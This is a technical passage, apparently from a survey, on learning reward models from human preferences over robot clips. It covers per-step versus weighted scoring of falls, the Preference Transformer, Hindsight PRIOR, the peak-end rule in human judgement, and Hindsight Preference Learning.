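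There is also a theoretical reason to expect learning to be harder from long clips. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study agents that receive feedback only at the end of each stretch of an episode, as either a sum of rewards or a yes-or-no verdict. For verdicts, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, and part of that limit grows exponentially with the length of the stretch. This happens because an S-shaped curve turns total rewards into probabilities. The curve is nearly flat where totals are large, so a small change in the reward for one step would almost certainly leave the verdict the same. The algorithm's allowance for uncertainty includes a factor that is about 2 when a stretch can total at most 1 point, and about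 148 when it can total 10. These results concern verdicts on single stretches, not comparisons, though the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons uses the same curve. An upper limit may also overstate the difficulty.

### One long fall or five short ones

Even if the reward model learns to score fallen steps lower, that score may not rank other clips correctly. Suppose two clips each show a robot walking for up to 100 steps. In clip A, the robot walks fast and earns 1 point per step for 97 steps, but lies on the ground for the other 3. In clip B, it walks more slowly, earns 0.8 points per step and never falls. If fallen steps score 0, A wins by 97 points to 80, although a person who objects to falls would choose B.

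The model can match that choice by giving each fallen step a score of −6. Clip A then totals 79, and B wins by one point. Any score below about −5.7 would also work. But this penalty applies to every step on the ground, so it depends on how long the robot lies there, not how often it falls. The table adds two more clips, one with a single fall that lasts 60 steps and one with five falls of 3 steps each. In the last column, the model instead subtracts 18 points at the start of each fall and scores the steps on the ground as zero.

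| Clip | No penalty | −6 per fallen step | −18 per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast, one fall of 3 steps | 97 | 79 | 79 |
| B: slower, no fall | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One fall, then 60 steps on the ground | 40 | −320 | 22 |
| Five falls of 3 steps each | 85 | −5 | −5 |

With a penalty per step, the single long fall totals −320 and ranks far below the five short ones. Whether a person would disagree depends on why they mind falls. Someone who worries about damage to the robot will prefer the single fall because it involves one impact instead of five. Someone who needs the robot to get across the room will prefer the robot that keeps getting up, and so will agree with the model's ranking. Someone who regards any fall as a failure may rank the two cases equally.

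No penalty per fallen step can match the rankings of the person who counts impacts. If a fallen step scores $-p$, the clip with the long fall totals $40-60p$ and the clip with five falls totals $85-15p$. The clip with the long fall scores higher only if $p$ is below −1, so lying on the ground would have to score higher than walking fast. But ranking B above A requires $p$ to be above 5.7.

Penalising the onset of a fall solves this. Any onset penalty above 17 puts B ahead of A and also ranks one fall above five. The state must contain enough information to detect the onset. If it includes the height and speed of the robot's torso, a fast drop may be enough, and the reward stays Markovian. Otherwise, a designer can add to the state whether the robot was upright at the previous step. But the onset may last only one step, so in a 100-step clip it receives only 1% of the training signal from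 each label, and the reward model needs still more varied comparisons to learn the penalty.

For the person who calls it a tie, the state would have to record whether the robot has already fallen in the clip, as with the judge who goes by the worst stumble. A designer who doesn't know which of these views people hold can instead use a model that learns from the labels how much each moment should count.

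### How the Preference Transformer weighs moments

Kim and colleagues designed the Preference Transformer, the model behind the double backflip, to do this. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence using attention, a calculation of how much to draw on each of the other items when processing a given item. The Preference Transformer uses attention twice, each time with a different rule about which steps it may draw on.

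1. It reads the states and actions of the clip, marked with their positions, and produces a summary of each moment. The summary at step $t$ can draw only on steps 1 to $t$. A further layer turns it into a reward $\hat r_t$, which therefore depends on the history so far and never on what comes later.
2. The same layer compares every step's summary with every other's. For each step it divides a total weight of 1 among all the steps in the clip, and it then averages these divisions. The result is an importance weight $w_t$ for each step. Later steps can affect this weight, so a fall at step 90 can change how much step 10 counts.
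3. It multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results.

The clip's score is

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t>0,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t=1$$

and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into a probability, as before. Because the weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of the rewards. If all the weights are equal and each reward depends only on the current step, the model ranks equally long clips in the same way as the per-step sum model.

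In the fall example, the original rewards are 1 for fast walking, 0.8 for slower walking and 0 for a fallen step. With equal weights, A scores 0.97 and B scores 0.8. If the three fallen steps instead get half of A's weight and the 97 walking steps share the other half, A scores $\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 1=0.5$. B still scores 0.8 because all its steps have the same reward, so B wins without any negative reward. Any weight above 20% on the fall is enough for B to win.

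The weights can also match any of the three views of falling. If the fallen steps together get half the weight however many falls there are, one fall and five falls both score 0.5, which suits the person who calls it a tie. If each fall instead gets as much weight as all the walking steps together, one fall takes half the total weight and five falls take five sixths, so the clips score 0.5 and about 0.17, which suits the person who counts impacts. A model that weighted each step on the ground equally would score the five short falls higher, much as the per-step penalty does.

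Weights change how labels affect the rewards. In the earlier derivation, each step's score had a coefficient of 1 in the total, so every step received a push of $1-P$. With a coefficient of $w_t$, the push on a step's reward becomes $w_t(1-P)$. If three fallen steps together have half the total weight, they receive half the total push instead of 3%. But the model has to learn these weights from the same labels as the rewards, and if the weights start out nearly equal, so do the pushes. When a clip loses a comparison, training shifts weight towards the steps with below-average rewards in that clip, and when it wins, towards those with above-average rewards. A fall can gain weight this way once its reward is slightly lower than that of other steps. Varied comparisons are still necessary, because weighting the steps doesn't add information to the labels.

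Changing the weights can also have the same effect on a clip's score as changing the rewards. With half the weight on the fall, A scores 0.5, which corresponds to a total of 50 over 100 equally weighted steps. A model with equal weights would give A the same total if each fallen step scored about −15.7. Both models fit the label on this pair equally well, so the label doesn't show whether the person gave the fall extra weight or disliked it more. Only comparisons between clips with different numbers and lengths of falls could distinguish these explanations.

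Kim and colleagues use the weights only to fit the labels. When an agent is trained, the model reads the most recent steps and supplies the reward $\hat r_t$ without its weight. In the fall example, the agent would get 1 for fast walking, 0.8 for slower walking and 0 for lying on the ground, the same rewards that gave A the higher total, 97 to 80. The model would therefore train an agent to walk fast and fall, even though it ranks the clips as the person does. For the agent to learn to avoid falls, the unweighted rewards have to be low enough during a fall. Kim and colleagues mention using the weights to train agents as future work.

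### The flipped ant and the falling walker

Kim and colleagues give two examples in which people and a scripted teacher disagree about a brief event. In the first, a four-legged simulated robot called an ant has to reach a goal in a maze. The scripted teacher prefers the clip in which the ant is closer to the goal, but the human prefers the other clip because the closer ant has flipped over. In the second, a two-legged robot has to walk to the right, and the scripted teacher ignores that it is falling. They call this decision "very myopic" and say that the hand-designed reward does not capture the context of the behaviour.

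Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves, following written instructions that partly settled the human side of these disagreements in advance. For the ant, they were to mark down a clip if the robot was left fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than in the other clip. For the walker, they were to mark down a robot that was about to fall or was walking abnormally, even if it had travelled further. The scripted teacher's formula had no such rule for the ant. For the walker, it combined forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for survival. A robot that is pitching forward may still be moving fast and may not yet have lost the survival bonus.

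The disagreements show first that a hand-written reward left out something people cared about, as when the formula rewarded speed and ignored posture. A Markovian reward could probably learn from the human labels to penalize flipping. The state of a simulated ant normally includes the torso's orientation, which shows whether the robot is upside down. Kim and colleagues do not list the recorded variables, so this needs checking, but if orientation is among them, a model that reads one step at a time can give every flipped step a low score. The walker's fall is similar if the state includes the angle and speed of its torso, because a robot that leans far forward and is still tipping is about to fall. If both states include these variables, neither example requires a history-dependent reward. The maze agents did better with the Preference Transformer than with a Markovian reward trained on the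 same human labels, but we can't tell from an overall score whether the flips were responsible.

A direct test would start with the comparisons in which one ant flips and the other doesn't. If a Markovian reward model ranks new pairs of this kind correctly, the ant's posture at each step gives it enough information. If it does so only after training on many more labels, the original data had too few labels for it to learn from such a brief event. If it still misranks pairs in which one ant flips briefly and the other stays flipped for a long time, people are probably counting or weighing flips in a way that a sum of per-step rewards can't represent.

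### What the weight curves show

Kim and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards and weights over two clips from the maze. In the successful one, the reward rises as the ant approaches the goal, and the weight spikes when the ant turns right towards it. In the failed one, the ant struggles to get out of a corner and then flips. The reward is low throughout, and when the ant flips, the reward drops further and the weight spikes. In additional videos, the edge of the picture is brighter in frames with higher weights.

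The curves show that the weights did not stay equal, and that high weights can coincide with events that seem important to a viewer. They also show that the weight and the reward measure different things, since the weight spikes at a good event in one clip and a bad one in the other. But two clips and a set of videos are only examples. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the weight spikes when nothing important happens, or how often it fails to spike at an important event. They also did not ask the labellers which moments had decided their judgements.

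Gao and colleagues argue that the Preference Transformer's attention weights are difficult to interpret because the model learns from labels on whole clips. In their box-closing task, the Preference Transformer's reward curve varied more than the standard model's but was still far from the benchmark's own reward. That comparison is imperfect because the benchmark's reward is a hand-written formula, not a record of what people noticed.

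It would be better to ask people to mark the moment that decided each comparison and check how often the highest weight falls on that moment. Researchers could also edit the clips. If the flip decided the judgement, replacing it with ordinary walking should change both the person's choice and the model's prediction, while replacing a stretch of the same length elsewhere should change neither.

### Other ways to find the moments that matter

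Since the labels alone provide so little information, later methods add information from other sources. Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. The method identifies which earlier steps the world model attends to when it makes a prediction. Verma and Metcalf assume that the steps most useful for predicting what follows also summarise the clip, and that people pay attention to the same steps. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the world model attended to the point from which the character jumps off a platform.

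The reward model itself still scores each step separately and adds up the scores. During training, Hindsight PRIOR takes the total $\hat G$ that the reward model currently gives a clip and divides it among the steps in proportion to the attention $\alpha_t$. The results become targets, and an additional loss pulls each step's reward towards its target:

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\text{mean of }\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat G\big)^2$$

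Unlike the Preference Transformer's weights, this information ends up in the rewards that the agent receives. But in clips like A, the additional loss can raise the reward for falling, because the formula gives every step's target the same sign as the clip's total. Suppose A totals 40 and the world model gives half of its attention to the three fallen steps. The target is then about +6.7 for each fallen step and about +0.2 for each walking step. If A totalled −40, the signs would be reversed, and each fallen step would get a much larger penalty than each walking step. Comparisons of equally long clips can't be relied on to prevent the problem, because they don't determine whether totals are positive or negative. The method fits best when the important steps are good ones in a clip with a positive total, or bad ones in a clip with a negative total.

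On six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE, the algorithm it extends, on average. On the arm tasks, its average success rate during training was 66% of that of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 56% for PEBBLE. On the locomotion tasks, it collected 59% as much reward as such an agent, compared with 48% for PEBBLE. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR with 20% wrong labels beat PEBBLE with no wrong labels. Dividing the total equally among the steps performed about as well as PEBBLE, so the choice of important steps contributed to the improvement. When the additional loss was strong enough to outweigh the preference labels, the agent learned nothing.

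A scripted teacher supplied all the labels in these tests. The results therefore show that outside information about important steps helps a model recover a per-step reward from few labels, but they don't show how people weigh different moments. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and that the method assumes people agree with the world model about which states are important.

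Gao and colleagues use an expert demonstration instead. For each step of a labelled clip, their method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and gives greater weight to closer matches. The clip's score is the weighted sum of Markovian rewards. With one demonstration and 200 comparisons, agents closed the box in 41% of attempts, compared with 2% for the standard reward model and 18% for an agent that only imitated the demonstration. On the easier task of opening a drawer, the weights raised success from 95% to 100%. They also tried using the weights to divide up the total, as Hindsight PRIOR does. This worked less well on all three tasks they compared (37% against 75% on a sweeping task with 200 labels), which they attribute to a conflict between the additional loss and the preference loss.

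Gao and colleagues ran a smaller test with 200 human labels for each of two tasks, and their method again did better than the Preference Transformer. But their method also had the extra demonstration, so the better result may not be due to the quality of its weights. They suggest that people judge by a few key states and that their method identifies these.

The method would probably identify the wrong steps in a clip that contains a fall. An expert who never falls provides no close match for a fallen step, so the method gives that step a low weight. If each fallen step in clip A gets a tenth of the weight of a walking step, the fall counts for about 0.3% of the clip, instead of the 3% it would get with equal weights. The method is much better suited to finding the moments when a task succeeds, such as the lid going onto the box, than to finding a brief failure.

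Taranovic and colleagues avoid having to identify which moment in a clip mattered. They argue that a model fitted to the totals of whole clips shouldn't be relied on to score single steps. Their method, PAWS, fits per-step scores in the usual way but uses only their total. It trains the agent to imitate recorded clips, giving more weight to clips with higher totals and the same weight to every action within a clip. On ten robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons, PAWS had a success rate of 78%, against 63% to 67% for versions that weighted each action by its own score. With 50 comparisons, PAWS reached 51% to 52% and the other versions 40% to 44%. Using a transformer rather than a simpler network to produce the scores made little difference.

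Those clips came from four policies of different skill, so a clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this is realistic, but acknowledge that the method is less effective when a clip mixes good and bad actions, as a long clip with a brief fall does. PAWS would give each of the 97 steps of fast walking in clip A the same weight as each of the three steps on the ground.

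## How people combine the moments of a clip into one judgement

Scoring a clip by adding up the scores of its single moments assumes that people judge clips the same way. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use the sum but say that its advantage is simplicity and mathematical convenience rather than good psychological evidence. Psychological studies of how people judge whole experiences, mostly painful ones, suggest that a few moments count for much more than the rest.

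Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) describe summation over time as an appealingly simple model of how people judge a whole experience. Under this model, adding unpleasant moments should make the experience worse overall and adding pleasant ones should make it better, a principle they call temporal monotonicity. They found that people's actual judgements are in tension with this principle. The peak-end rule describes those judgements better. It predicts that an overall judgement will be close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one, so the length of the experience hardly matters, an effect called duration neglect. The weight on the last moment is a form of recency, the tendency to give more weight to what happened most recently.

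### Experiments on pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes a cold-water experiment with two trials. In the short trial, people held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose gradually to 15 °C. Most of them found the last 30 seconds still painful, but distinctly less so than the first 60. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the long one.

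The long trial contained all the pain of the short trial plus more, so anyone who added up the pain would choose the short one. Suppose each ten seconds at 14 °C scores −8, and the long trial's three extra, warmer ten-second stretches score −7, −6 and −5. The short trial totals −48 and the long one −66. Averaging the worst and last moments instead gives −8 for the short trial and −6.5 for the long one, which puts the long trial ahead.

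A model that adds up per-step rewards could match this choice only if it gave the last 30 seconds a positive total, because the trials are otherwise the same. If a dry hand scores 0, an agent trained on that reward would keep its hand in painfully cold water rather than take it out.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which uses shock waves to break up stones in the body. Patients rated their pain during the procedure, at one-minute intervals according to Shadmehr (2013), and later judged the total pain. Those later judgements correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes. This is weaker evidence than the cold-water choice, because patients with a higher peak probably had more pain throughout, which could partly explain the correlation with the peak.

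*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) summarises earlier research the same way. The worst pain and the pain just before the end strongly affect the overall judgement, and duration has relatively little effect. Kahneman and colleagues also report that the peak and final ratings predicted how people judged film clips, while the length of the clip was not an independent predictor. Film clips are closer to the videos used in reward learning, though the viewers rated their own feelings and not the quality of someone's work.

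The peak-end rule leaves out whether a sequence improves and how its good and bad parts are spread out, which other research has found people also care about. The long cold-water trial improves towards its end, so the result could reflect either a liking for improvement or a heavy weight on the last moment. Shadmehr describes an experiment with a similar ambiguity, in which people had to produce a force and preferred one that faded gradually, even though it lasted longer. Comparing the sequences 8, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, 7, 7, 6, 5, where higher numbers are better, would separate the explanations. The peak-end rule scores both at 6.5, but someone who likes improvement would favour the first, and someone who adds up the moments would favour the second by 33 to 22.

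The peak-end rule also needs a neutral point, since the most intense moment may be good or bad. For example, a clip with moments scored −3, 2 and 1 has a peak-end score of −1, because its most intense moment is −3. It loses to a clip scored 0 throughout. If we add 4 to every moment in both clips, the first becomes 1, 6 and 5 and wins by 5.5 to 4. The two clips have equal sums in both cases. A per-step sum model trained on equally long clips has an arbitrary zero, so a designer has to decide what counts as neutral before applying the rule to its scores.

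### Three ways to judge the same clips

Suppose a person watches a robot wipe a table and gives each of five moments a score out of 10. The table compares three ways of combining those scores into one judgement. In the last column, each moment counts twice as much as the one before it.

| Moments | Sum | Average of peak and end | Weighted towards the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 4 | 7.75 |
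| 2, 2, 2, 3, 8 | 17 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 8, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 17 | 5 | 4.4 |

The steady clip has the highest sum, but the rising clip scores highest in the other two columns. If the person judges by the sum, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 95% chance that they choose the steady clip over the rising one. If they judge by peak and end, it gives a 98% chance that they choose the rising clip. Reversing the rising clip lowers its peak-end score from 8 to 5 but doesn't change its sum.

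The last column is a simple version of a short-sighted teacher. For moments with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_k$, its formula is

$$R(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{k}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_t$$

with $\gamma=\tfrac12$. Unlike ordinary discounting, this formula shrinks the earlier steps. *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021, simulates this kind of judge. Early and colleagues describe its bias as one that grows steadily towards recently viewed steps, because human memory is limited.

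The ranking depends on the strength of the bias. With $\gamma=0.9$, the steady clip again scores highest, at 16.4, compared with 15.1 for the rising clip and 12.9 for the falling one. The peak-end rule ranks the falling clip above the steady one. A bias that only grows towards the end cannot do this at any strength, because it always gives the least weight to the falling clip's one excellent moment. A reward model that works with a short-sighted teacher may therefore still fail with people who remember an early peak.

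A per-step sum model can learn part of the peak-end rule, because its score for each moment can differ from the person's. For example, it could give 0 to moments that the person scores at 2 or 3, 1 to those at 4, and 9 to those at 8. The rising clip then totals 9, which beats the steady clip's 5. But the falling clip also totals 9, although the person likes it much less than the rising one. A clip with two excellent moments, such as 2, 2, 8, 3, 8, totals 18, although its peak-end score is 8, the same as the rising clip's.

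These errors come from spreading credit wrongly across the moments of a clip. The person judges each moment by that moment alone, but doesn't combine those judgements by adding them up. Importance weights could approximate the peak-end rule by putting half the weight on the peak and half on the end.

### From pain to clips of robots

People who label clips watch someone else's work, often very briefly. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues judged each pair of clips within seconds, so they had little time to forget the beginning. If recency comes from limited memory, it should be weaker in their judgements than in patients' judgements of a medical procedure.

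The end of a clip can also deserve extra weight. If the 8 in the rising clip marks the moment when the table becomes clean, even a judge with a perfect memory might choose that clip. A heavy weight on the end then reflects the purpose of the task, and removing it would make the reward worse.

A painful procedure has a real end, whereas software often cuts a clip from the middle of an episode. Suppose a robot bumps into a shelf, which scores −8, and then drives on normally, which scores 0. If the clip stops at the bump, the average of the peak and the end is −8. If it runs for one more second, the average is −4. The sum is −8 in both cases. The label from someone who judges by the peak-end rule would therefore depend partly on where the software cut the clip.

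Bewley and Lecue tried to weaken such effects by changing how they showed the videos. They point out that a line plot shows a whole trajectory at once, while a video unfolds over time, so viewers may favour its later and more intense parts. If people watch two videos one after the other, the first may also influence how they judge the second. Bewley and Lecue therefore placed the videos side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit, hoping to "partially mitigate" the peak-end effect.

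Looping should help most with recency, because the last moment leads straight back to the first. It is less clear why looping would reduce the weight of the peak, which viewers see again on every pass. Bewley and Lecue did not compare looped videos with videos shown once, so they didn't measure the size of the effect or how much looping reduced it.

Their results with people were mixed. Using preferences from 62 participants, they trained agents that did well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed at a maze and a driving task. They attribute the failures to coincidences in the data. In the maze, most trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the model rewarded the whole upper third and the agent had no reason to go on to the food. That error could occur even if every participant judged each clip by exactly summing the value of its moments.

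Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate individual clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants could replay each clip freely and chose their own rating scales. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar total benchmark reward. The peak-end rule could produce this pattern, but so could inconsistent rating or participants caring about something the benchmark's reward doesn't measure.

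The written instructions make the peak-end rule harder to detect. Participants judging the robot arm had instructions to prefer staying near the target throughout the clip to reaching it several times, and reaching it several times to reaching it once and leaving. Anyone who followed these instructions paid attention to duration, even if they would otherwise have ignored it. The hopping clips also make the rule harder to detect, because they could last up to 200 steps but ended early if the robot fell, so a bad ending usually went with a short clip.

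Kharyal and colleagues released the ratings with the recorded states and actions, so a first test is possible. Researchers could compute the benchmark's reward at each step of the arm clips, which all have 50 steps, and check whether the peak and the last few steps predict the ratings better than the total does. A clear result in favour of the peak and end would be striking, since the instructions pushed raters away from judging that way. A null result would be weak evidence about how people judge without such instructions.

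Any bias also seems to have done limited harm in this study. Even though the reward model was a discounted sum, agents trained on the human ratings did almost as well on the arm task as agents trained on simulated ratings, which followed the benchmark's totals exactly. But Kharyal and colleagues measured performance by the benchmark's reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether people liked the resulting behaviour.

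Neither Bewley and Lecue nor Kharyal and colleagues tested the peak-end rule on people judging agents, so it is uncertain how strongly the rule applies to those judgements. Such evidence is scarce because researchers in the field often don't test their algorithms on other people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than the authors.

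### Whether to learn the bias or correct it

If people do judge agents partly by the peak and the end, a reward model that reproduces this will predict their choices better, but it may also train a worse agent. A clip whose moments a person scores 2, 2, 2, 3 and 8 has a peak-end score of 8. A clip scored 7 throughout has a peak-end score of only 7, even though the person liked four of its five moments better. An agent that maximised this score could therefore do poor work for most of a clip, as long as it finished very well.

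Kharyal and colleagues show that their method can recover the right ranking from noisy ratings as long as the average ratings keep that ranking. If everyone overrates a strong finish, the average ratings can put clips in the wrong order, and collecting more labels would not fix this.

An agent can also come to favour paths with high peak rewards without learning this from people. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With discounting, the steady path was worth about 16.1 and the other about 12.8. Under some settings of a common learning method, the network rated the path with the peak higher. The error disappeared when they used an optimiser that scales down unusually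 large updates. Veselý and colleagues suggest that human judgements might have a similar origin, but they tested no people. Their result means that anyone who sees an agent favour peaks should check the learning algorithm before attributing the preference to the reward model.

*Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) adds another reason to correct the bias. In its theoretical model, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options and tends to pick the one with the best single payoff so far. An option's best payoff is likely to rise as the agent tries it more often, so early choices reinforce themselves. The agent can get stuck on the option with the lower average payoff, though some randomness in its choices helps it escape.

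The argument for learning the bias is strongest when the goal is a good judgement from the person. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. If customers rate a trip by its best day and its last one, the agent can spend more of the budget on those days. Customers who travel partly for the memories may be happy with that.

*Memories of colonoscopy* describes a trial with 682 outpatients in which doctors extended half of the procedures by briefly leaving the tip of the instrument in the rectum. They did this to give patients a less painful memory and make them more likely to return for later examinations. If we judge the procedure by its total pain, the extra time only makes it worse, so the justification for adding it depends on what the memory leads patients to do.

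Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, also favour using the bias. They treat the uneven weighting of moments as a signal to act on, where most alignment methods, in their view, treat it as an error to correct. Their system controls language-model agents that work over several turns, and it shifts computing effort towards bad moments and endings. It scores a run by

$$Q=w_p\max(q_1,\dots,q_T)+w_e\,\frac{q_{T-1}+q_T}{2}$$

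where $q_t$ is the quality of turn $t$ and the weights $w_p$ and $w_e$ set how much the peak and the ending count. This formula doesn't directly reward one of the things the system is meant to do. If the turns score 8, 1, 6 and 6, raising the 1 to a 5 leaves both the maximum and the ending unchanged. The repair pays off only if it improves later turns or lowers a separate penalty for frustration. In runs of eight turns, the system had higher quality scores than the alternatives, but these came from automatic measures. They don't establish that people would prefer the results.

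Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should follow such biases, but argue that the reward model has to include them either way. Suppose a robot fetches a cup and then hands it over, and a person values each action at 1 but gives the fetching only half as much weight by the end of the clip. A model that only sums per-step rewards, trained on this person's choices, will tend to score fetching at about half the value of handing over. A model that includes the recency weights can learn 1 for both, and the designer can then drop the weights when training the agent. As with falls, this works only if the clips vary enough, for example if some show fetching late or handing over early.

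But a model can include a bias in a form that nobody can remove. The hidden state that Early and colleagues propose could represent the peak-end rule with two numbers, the highest score so far and the judgement up to the previous moment. The reward for each moment is then the change in the judgement. For 2, 2, 2, 3, 8 the rewards are 2, 0, 0, 1 and 5, which total 8. For the reversed clip they are 8, −2.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, which total 5. A network that produced these rewards would predict the person's judgements perfectly, but the rewards would not be the person's scores for the individual moments, so an agent trained on them would inherit the bias.

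To correct the bias, a designer needs a model that separates the value of each moment from the rule for combining them. To collect the data, designers could follow the 1996 pain study, whose patients gave ratings both during the procedure and afterwards. People could rate an agent's behaviour as the video plays and then once more as a whole. The running ratings would show what each moment was worth to them, and comparing those with the final rating would show how they combined the moments.

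## Actions judged by how things turned out or could have turned out

The score an action deserves can depend on what came after it. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins looks shrewd in the recording, though buying tickets loses money on average. A person comparing clips sees one outcome of each action, and a reward model has to estimate from many such comparisons how good the action is in general.

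### A gamble that the labels overrate

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses a choice between two actions to illustrate the difficulty. A risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time. A safe action always leads to a neutral state worth 0. If the good state is worth 1 and the bad one −1, the risky action is worth −0.8 on average, so the safe one is better.

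The training data are four comparisons between two-step clips, and all four labels agree with the true reward. If the model starts with equal scores, each label pushes the score of every step in the preferred clip up by 0.5 and the score of every step in the other clip down by 0.5.

| Preferred clip | Other clip | Push on risky action | Push on safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, then good | Safe, then neutral | +0.5 | −0.5 |
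| Risky, then good | Safe, then neutral | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Risky, then good | Risky, then bad | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, then neutral | Risky, then bad | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| All four together | | +0.5 | −0.5 |

So four correct labels raise the score of the worse action and lower the score of the better one. This is partly because of which clips were chosen. The risky action appears five times and leads to the good state in three of them, a rate of 60%, compared with 10% in practice. If the data instead compared the safe action with one lucky outcome of the risky action and nine unlucky ones, the same calculation would lower the risky action's score by 4.

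The rest of the fault is ambiguous credit. Nothing in this example is hidden, and the true reward is Markovian, since it depends only on which state the agent is in. A per-step sum model could represent it exactly. But the labels constrain only the totals of whole clips, and quite different rewards have the same totals:

| Step | True reward | Another reward with the same totals |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 0 | 2 |
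| Good state | 1 | −1 |
| Bad state | −1 | −3 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral state | 0 | 0 |

The lucky gamble totals 1, the unlucky one −1 and the safe clip 0 under both rewards, so comparing these clips can't distinguish one reward from the other. The researchers trained a per-step sum model on the four labels 500 times, each time from a different random starting point. The model predicted every label correctly in every run, but in almost half of the runs it scored the risky action above the safe one. The result probably varied because training doesn't correct random differences in the starting scores if they leave the totals unchanged.

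An agent trained on the misleading scores won't necessarily gamble. If it counts later rewards in full and has learned the true odds, it expects −0.8 from the risky action under either reward. But if its discount factor is below about 0.71, it will gamble under the second reward, because the reward of 2 arrives immediately and the losses come later. The researchers accept that training may still find the best policy, but argue that better scores make it easier to find.

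### Averaging over likely futures

The proposed remedy, Hindsight Preference Learning (HPL), gives the reward model information about later events while it learns from the labels, then averages its rewards over possible outcomes to remove the effect of luck before the agent trains.

1. The reward for a step takes the next $k$ steps of the clip as an extra input, and the clip's score is the sum $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t\mid\sigma_{t:t+k})$. The risky action can now have one score when it leads to the good state and another when it leads to the bad one.
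2. A stretch of future states and actions is a large input, so a network called a variational autoencoder compresses it into a short code $z_t$. One part of the network turns the future into a code, another learns to reconstruct the future from the code and the current step, and a further part, $f$, learns which codes are likely given only the current state and action. This network trains on a large set of unlabelled recordings.
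3. The reward model trains on people's comparisons in the usual way, with the code standing in for the future.
4. For each step of the unlabelled recordings, the method draws $N=20$ codes from $f$ and averages the rewards:

$$r(s,a)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(s,a,z^{(i)}\big),\qquad z^{(i)}\sim f(\cdot\mid s,a)$$

The agent therefore trains on an ordinary Markovian reward. In the gambling example, the first update from the four labels gives the risky action +1.5 when the good state follows and −1 when the bad state follows, while the safe action gets −0.5. Weighted by the true odds, the risky action averages 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.75, so the safe action now scores higher. HPL also consistently ranked the safe action higher in the 500 runs.

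The correction depends on outcomes being about as likely in the unlabelled recordings as they are in reality. Those odds also depend on what the recorded agents did next. If they usually wasted a good opportunity, an action that creates that opportunity gets a low average, even if a more skilful agent would use it well.

The researchers tested HPL on simulated robots, using human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected. In the table, a score of 0 means the robot did as well as one acting at random, and 100 means it did as well as an expert, as measured by the benchmark's own reward. In the pen task, a robot hand must rotate a pen.

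| Task and recordings | Per-step sum | Preference Transformer | HPL | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, saved during training | 64.3 | 77.4 | 83.0 | 97.4 |
| Hopper, half from an expert | 86.3 | 78.7 | 104.0 | 107.4 |
| Walker, saved during training | 69.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 82.2 |
| Walker, half from an expert | 90.8 | 102.2 | 108.9 | 111.7 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 14.1 | 11.2 | 70.9 | 78.5 |
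| Pen, demonstrations and imitations | 13.8 | 11.9 | 33.1 | 83.4 |

Among the learned rewards, HPL scores highest on five of the six tasks, and the per-step sum model scores highest on the other. HPL's largest gain is on the pen task with human demonstrations, though its scores there varied widely between runs (standard deviation 23). On the other pen task, simply imitating the preferred clips scored 31.1, almost as high as HPL.

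Differences in implementation can affect scores more than differences between methods. On the first Hopper task, Kim and colleagues reported a score of 11.56 for a Markovian reward, while the HPL researchers got 64.3 with their own implementation. This 53-point difference between two versions of the same baseline is much larger than HPL's 19-point lead on that task. The HPL researchers found that details such as reward scaling can greatly affect performance.

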